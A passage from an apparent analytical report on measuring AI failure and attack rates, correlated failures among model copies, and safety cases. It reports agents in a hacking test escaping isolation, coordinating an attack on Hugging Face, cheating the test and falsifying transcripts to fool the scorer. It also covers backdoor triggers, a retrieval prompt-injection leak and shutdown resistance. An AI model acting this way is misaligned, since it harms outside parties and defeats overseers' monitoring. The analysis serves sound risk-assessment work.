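When effort means the number of tries at one prompt, S(k) is (1 − q)^k, as before. On this view, a rate still exists when there is an adversary, but it is conditional on the adversary, as it was on the operational profile. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly want AI evaluators to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, and what resources and information the attacker has. This makes a claim such as "less than 5% of these requests succeed within 1,000 tries using this technique" definite enough for another team to test.

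The reply works well for automated repetition. Feng and colleagues made their forecasts for a stated budget, and these removed most of the simpler method's error. An operator can also act on the number. If a service reliably cuts a user off after 100 tries, that user has at most a 9.5% chance of getting at least one failure from a prompt with q = 0.1%. Estimates for budgets stated in money go out of date faster. At $10 per run, $10,000 buys 1,000 runs, which gives a 63% chance of at least one failure when q is 0.1%. If prices halve, the same money gives an 86% chance.

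Estimating a failure rate works less well when skilled people are searching for the failure, because the natural trial is then a whole campaign rather than a single prompt. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 independent teams 100 hours each and none of them succeeds. The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that a similar team would succeed less than 14% of the time. Bringing that figure below 1% would take about 300 teams and 30,000 hours, if none of them succeeded either. The claim would cover only teams with similar skills, using the techniques available at the time.

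A failed search by a good team can still be strong evidence that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a hypothetical team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search by that team divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one half as often, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. A team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when its search fails. But evaluators rarely know either percentage, because measuring them requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

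Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged problems with their proposal. Attackers learn, abandon approaches that don't work and invent ones that nobody had imagined, so security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations assume. Even a failed attempt can teach the attacker something that makes the next one more likely to succeed, and after a first breach, many more may follow with little effort. They advised starting with systems that need only modest security, where breaches are common enough to study. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment to test whether researchers could collect the necessary data.

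Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, judged that the usual models of random failure roughly suit software bugs but are "Not OK for attacks or malicious design faults". Their objection does not rule out a measure based on effort, which Littlewood and colleagues proposed because time was the wrong variable.

Planted faults are harder to accommodate because the attacker spends the effort before the system enters service and can then set off the fault with almost no further effort. With a trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, S(e) is close to 1 for any realistic amount of effort by people without the key, and zero after a single try by the person who has it. The rate therefore depends on what the attacker knows as well as on effort, and testers who lack the key cannot measure the key-holder's rate. Littlewood and colleagues left such faults out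 of their effort model and suggested separately estimating the probability that a system contains none. Evidence for that would have to come from how the model was trained and who had access to it. Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, discuss having the client supply the random numbers used in training, so that a dishonest trainer cannot hide a trigger in them.

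## Whether rates per run add up to a figure for risk

A developer can use the failure rate for a stated group of users to work out how many failures to expect. But anyone setting a risk tolerance, a limit on acceptable risk, wants to know how much harm to expect, which requires several more numbers.

### From failures to harm

The simplest calculation multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per day = N × R × s × H

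Here N is the number of runs a day, R is the failure rate per run, s is the share of failures that get past every other safeguard, and H is the average harm from a failure that does.

If a model fails once in a million runs and people run it a billion times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. If a filter misses 1% of those failures, ten get through. If each is a mistaken refund of $500, the expected loss is $5,000 a day. The company can measure all four quantities and check the answer against its accounts.

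Suppose the ten failures a day are pieces of dangerous technical advice. Nearly all of them cause no harm, but a small share lead to a disaster that costs $10 billion. On average, a disaster happens about once in 270 years if that share is one in a million, and once in 100 days if it is one in 1,000. The model fails ten times a day in both cases. Running it more often would not show which share is right, because that depends on what people do with the advice.

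Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 daily failures are trivial and ten are serious, and the filter catches all the trivial ones and none of the serious ones. It misses only 1% of failures but prevents no serious harm. The developer therefore needs separate values of s and H for each kind of failure, and serious failures often have the least data.

### Copies that fail together

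The formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether failures cluster. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 32, and 95% of days have between about 940 and 1,060 failures. A model that has no failures for 999 days and a million on the next also averages 1,000 a day.

Language models can produce the second pattern because all copies of a model share the same weights. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components at once. A flaw in the weights can cause this kind of failure, and drawing a fresh seed for each run does not remove the flaw. If a phrase that raises the failure probability to 10% becomes popular overnight, and users include it in 10 million messages the next day, the model will fail about a million times that day.

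The correlation r, used earlier for repeated runs of one prompt, can also describe agents working at the same time. If 1,200 agents each fail 1% of the time, the variance of the number of failures is 1 + 1,199r times what it would be if the agents were independent.

| Correlation between agents | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 12.4 |
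| 0.1 | 12 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 12 | 119.4 |

In the last row, all 1,200 agents fail together on 1% of occasions and none fail on the others. A tester who ran one agent on each of many occasions would measure a 1% failure rate in every row.

Dependence can also raise s, just as a shared flaw weakened the backup database. Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in a million runs, and a second model checks its answers and misses one bad answer in 1,000. If the two models' mistakes are independent, a bad answer gets through about once in a billion runs. But if the checker is a copy of the first model and misses 10% of the bad answers because it shares the flaw that caused them, a bad answer gets through about once in 10 million runs, a hundred times as often.

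### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and sent investigators to OpenAI's offices.

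If 1,200 independent agents each had a 1% chance of joining the attack, about 12 would join, with a standard deviation of 3.4. About 700 joined, which is about 200 standard deviations higher. This rules out independent agents with a 1% chance each, but not independence itself, since independent agents with a 58% chance each would also produce about 700 attackers.

The timing and the messages are better evidence of dependence. After one agent posted a method and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Their reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating on the test, and because they were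 generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

The 58% is a share of the agents on the board, not of all the agents in the test. METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands". About 700 agents joined the attack, which would be 3.5% of 20,000 or 1.4% of 50,000. If 20,000 independent agents each had a 3.5% chance of attacking something, they would also produce about 700 attackers, but these would be working separately. METR judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. The harm from 700 agents acting together can therefore be much more than 700 times the harm from one, so H depends on how many agents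 fail at once.

Several things linked the agents. Most of them shared the same weights. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents also faced the same difficulty, since those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Once they found the board, they also influenced each other directly. Because these links were all present at once, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

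Direct influence makes it especially hard to use a rate measured on isolated agents. Suppose each agent that breaks a rule leads m others to break it, on average, and each of those leads m more. One initial failure then produces a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

failures, as long as m is below 1. If m is 0.5, the total is twice the number of initial failures, and if m is 0.9, it is ten times the number. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the spread stops only when the agents run out or somebody intervenes. A test of isolated agents measures only the initial failures and says nothing about m.

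The agents also weakened a safeguard by falsifying records of their actions. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, and the count may be too low because the AI classifier that searched the transcripts missed some cases. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. But the technique spread through the same message board as the attack. If agents used it more widely, a monitor that relied on transcripts could become less accurate for many agents at the same time as many were misbehaving, so s would rise along with R.

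OpenAI has since put more emphasis on combining safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. A monitor may depend on what a model writes, but a network's isolation from the internet does not. A second monitor would add little if it read the same falsified record as the first.

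### Measurements and judgements in risk assessments

Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that this approach does not carry over to neural networks, because nobody can divide a network into parts with separate failure rates. A model's behaviour may also change after further training or a new release, and it may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. They compare such a model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

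Under their framework, assessors trace pathways from a feature of the AI system to harm in society, working both forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from possible harms. They then place each risk's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Test results and records of past use inform these choices, but when a harm has no precedent, experts have to judge which band fits.

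One of their examples is an AI that looks up answers in a collection of documents. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions, the AI reads it while answering a routine question, and it sends private data to an outsider. Testers can measure how often the AI obeys such instructions. Suppose the answer is 2%. Assessors must still estimate how likely it is that an attacker gets a document into the collection and how likely it is that no other control stops the data from leaving. If they put each of these between 1% and 10%, the probability of a leak is between

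0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 in a million

and

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 in 10,000.

The upper figure is a hundred times the lower one, and measuring the 2% more precisely would not narrow the range. The severity of the leak adds more uncertainty.

The framework combines all the assessed risks into a report card. Expected harms can be added even when the risks are dependent, but the total omits any pathway that nobody listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend a generous margin for unforeseen risks, whose size is another judgement. They also cite aviation's assurance levels as a precedent for using probabilities, but DO-178C does not give software a failure rate, so the precedent is weaker than it appears.

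The same difficulty in moving from tests to outcomes arises under European rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Testers can count how often a model resists a shutdown instruction in a simulated office. Whether people would lose the ability to shut it down depends on who controls the computers, how quickly anyone would notice and whether the model could copy itself elsewhere. These have no measured frequencies, so an estimate has to rely on experts. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law. It covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight.

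A developer can also present its evidence as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any company continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

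Some inputs to these safety cases are measurable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block training. They would also run live monitors with high recall, meaning the monitors catch a large share of misbehaviour. If a monitor caught all of 300 staged examples, the 3/p rule would support a recall above 99% with 95% confidence, but only for misbehaviour like those examples.

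The final decision is a judgement. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, 卜 explains that someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk separately, and write a dissent covering both. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. This procedure may well catch mistakes that a calculation would miss, but two careful reviewers could disagree about the same measurements.

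Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses of safety cases in general. Developers may define the context too narrowly, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. A safety case for the July test that relied on the agents being isolated would have failed because they were not isolated. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines would require developers to have a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered flaw might invalidate a safety case.

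### Missing constraints and acceptable risk

In Leveson's view, a risk figure can distract people from a constraint that a system fails to enforce. OpenAI wanted to isolate its agents, but their separate sandboxes shared an internal service that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep users apart. Measuring how often single agents broke rules would not have revealed this, and a low rate might have reassured people. An engineer who asked what enforced the isolation could have found the gap without running any agents.

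A figure for risk also makes it easier to justify leaving out a safeguard. Suppose unapproved refunds cost a company $5,000 a day, and a check in the payment software would cost $8,000 a day to run. The company will leave out the check, which may be sensible for refunds. But the benefit of a safeguard against dangerous advice depends on whether one piece of advice in a million or one in 1,000 leads to disaster. A manager who wants to avoid the expense can pick the lower estimate, and nobody will have the data to show that it is wrong.

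The reply is that without a number, nobody can check whether a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone has to decide where unacceptable risk begins. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for lacking measurable thresholds, which leaves the policies open to loose interpretation. A STAMP analysis does not remove the need for such a decision. Barrett and colleagues say they did not design their framework to determine whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. An analyst could use it to list 40 ways to lose control of an AI, but the company would still have to decide whether its protection against each was good enough.

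A number helps settle that question only if it measures the right thing and other people can check it. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far future AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is precise, but it measures ability, not the probability or severity of any harm. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code, and its chief scientist accepts that such values are hard to compare between laboratories.

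Assessors can use both approaches by listing the constraints first and then measuring how reliably each safeguard enforces them. The list will show any constraint that nothing enforces, whereas a single total for the whole system could hide it. This does not make the total any more certain, because it still includes the unmeasured steps between a failure and its consequences.

### Comparing versions and predicting catastrophes

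Some decisions don't require those unmeasured steps. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a model once each on the same 10,000 prompts, and the old version fails 40 times and the new one 70 times. Treating the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, so the developer has probably found a regression (a change for the worse). If N, s and H are the same for both versions, they cancel out when the developer compares the expected harms:

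(N × 0.70% × s × H) / (N × 0.40% × s × H) = 1.75

The new version can be expected to cause about 1.75 times as much harm of this kind as the old one (95% interval about 1.2 to 2.6), even if nobody knows how much the old one caused.

The comparison can mislead if the new version fails in different ways. Suppose it fails half as often, but its failures are ten times as likely to get past the monitor, perhaps because it writes out less of its plan. It would then cause five times as much harm. A comparison on one test also may not hold on another. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's hacking test and the UK AI Security Institute's.

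Small increases in failure rate also take many runs to detect. If a model's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% between versions, a developer needs about 23,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs is affordable for short answers but expensive for agents that work for days.

Absolute claims about catastrophes are much harder to support. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Aircraft manufacturers can collect experience faster by counting hours flown across a whole fleet. Aircraft of one type also share design flaws, but they mostly meet dangerous circumstances separately, and a failure in one does not cause failures in the others.

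Running 30,000 copies of a model for one year would provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent years. If the correlation between copies, r, was 0.1, they would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent years, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. The copies would all run during the same year, so a shared flaw would go untested in every copy if its trigger did not appear that year. The record would also be much less informative once the developer replaced the model.

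A low figure for catastrophic risk therefore has to rely mainly on judgements about pathways, safeguards and severity. But measured failures can disprove such a figure or an assumption behind it. Suppose a safety case assumes that agents escape their sandbox less than once in a million runs, and one escapes within the first 10,000. If the assumption were true and the runs were independent, the chance of this would be less than 1%. Even a single incident can make a developer change its assumptions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.
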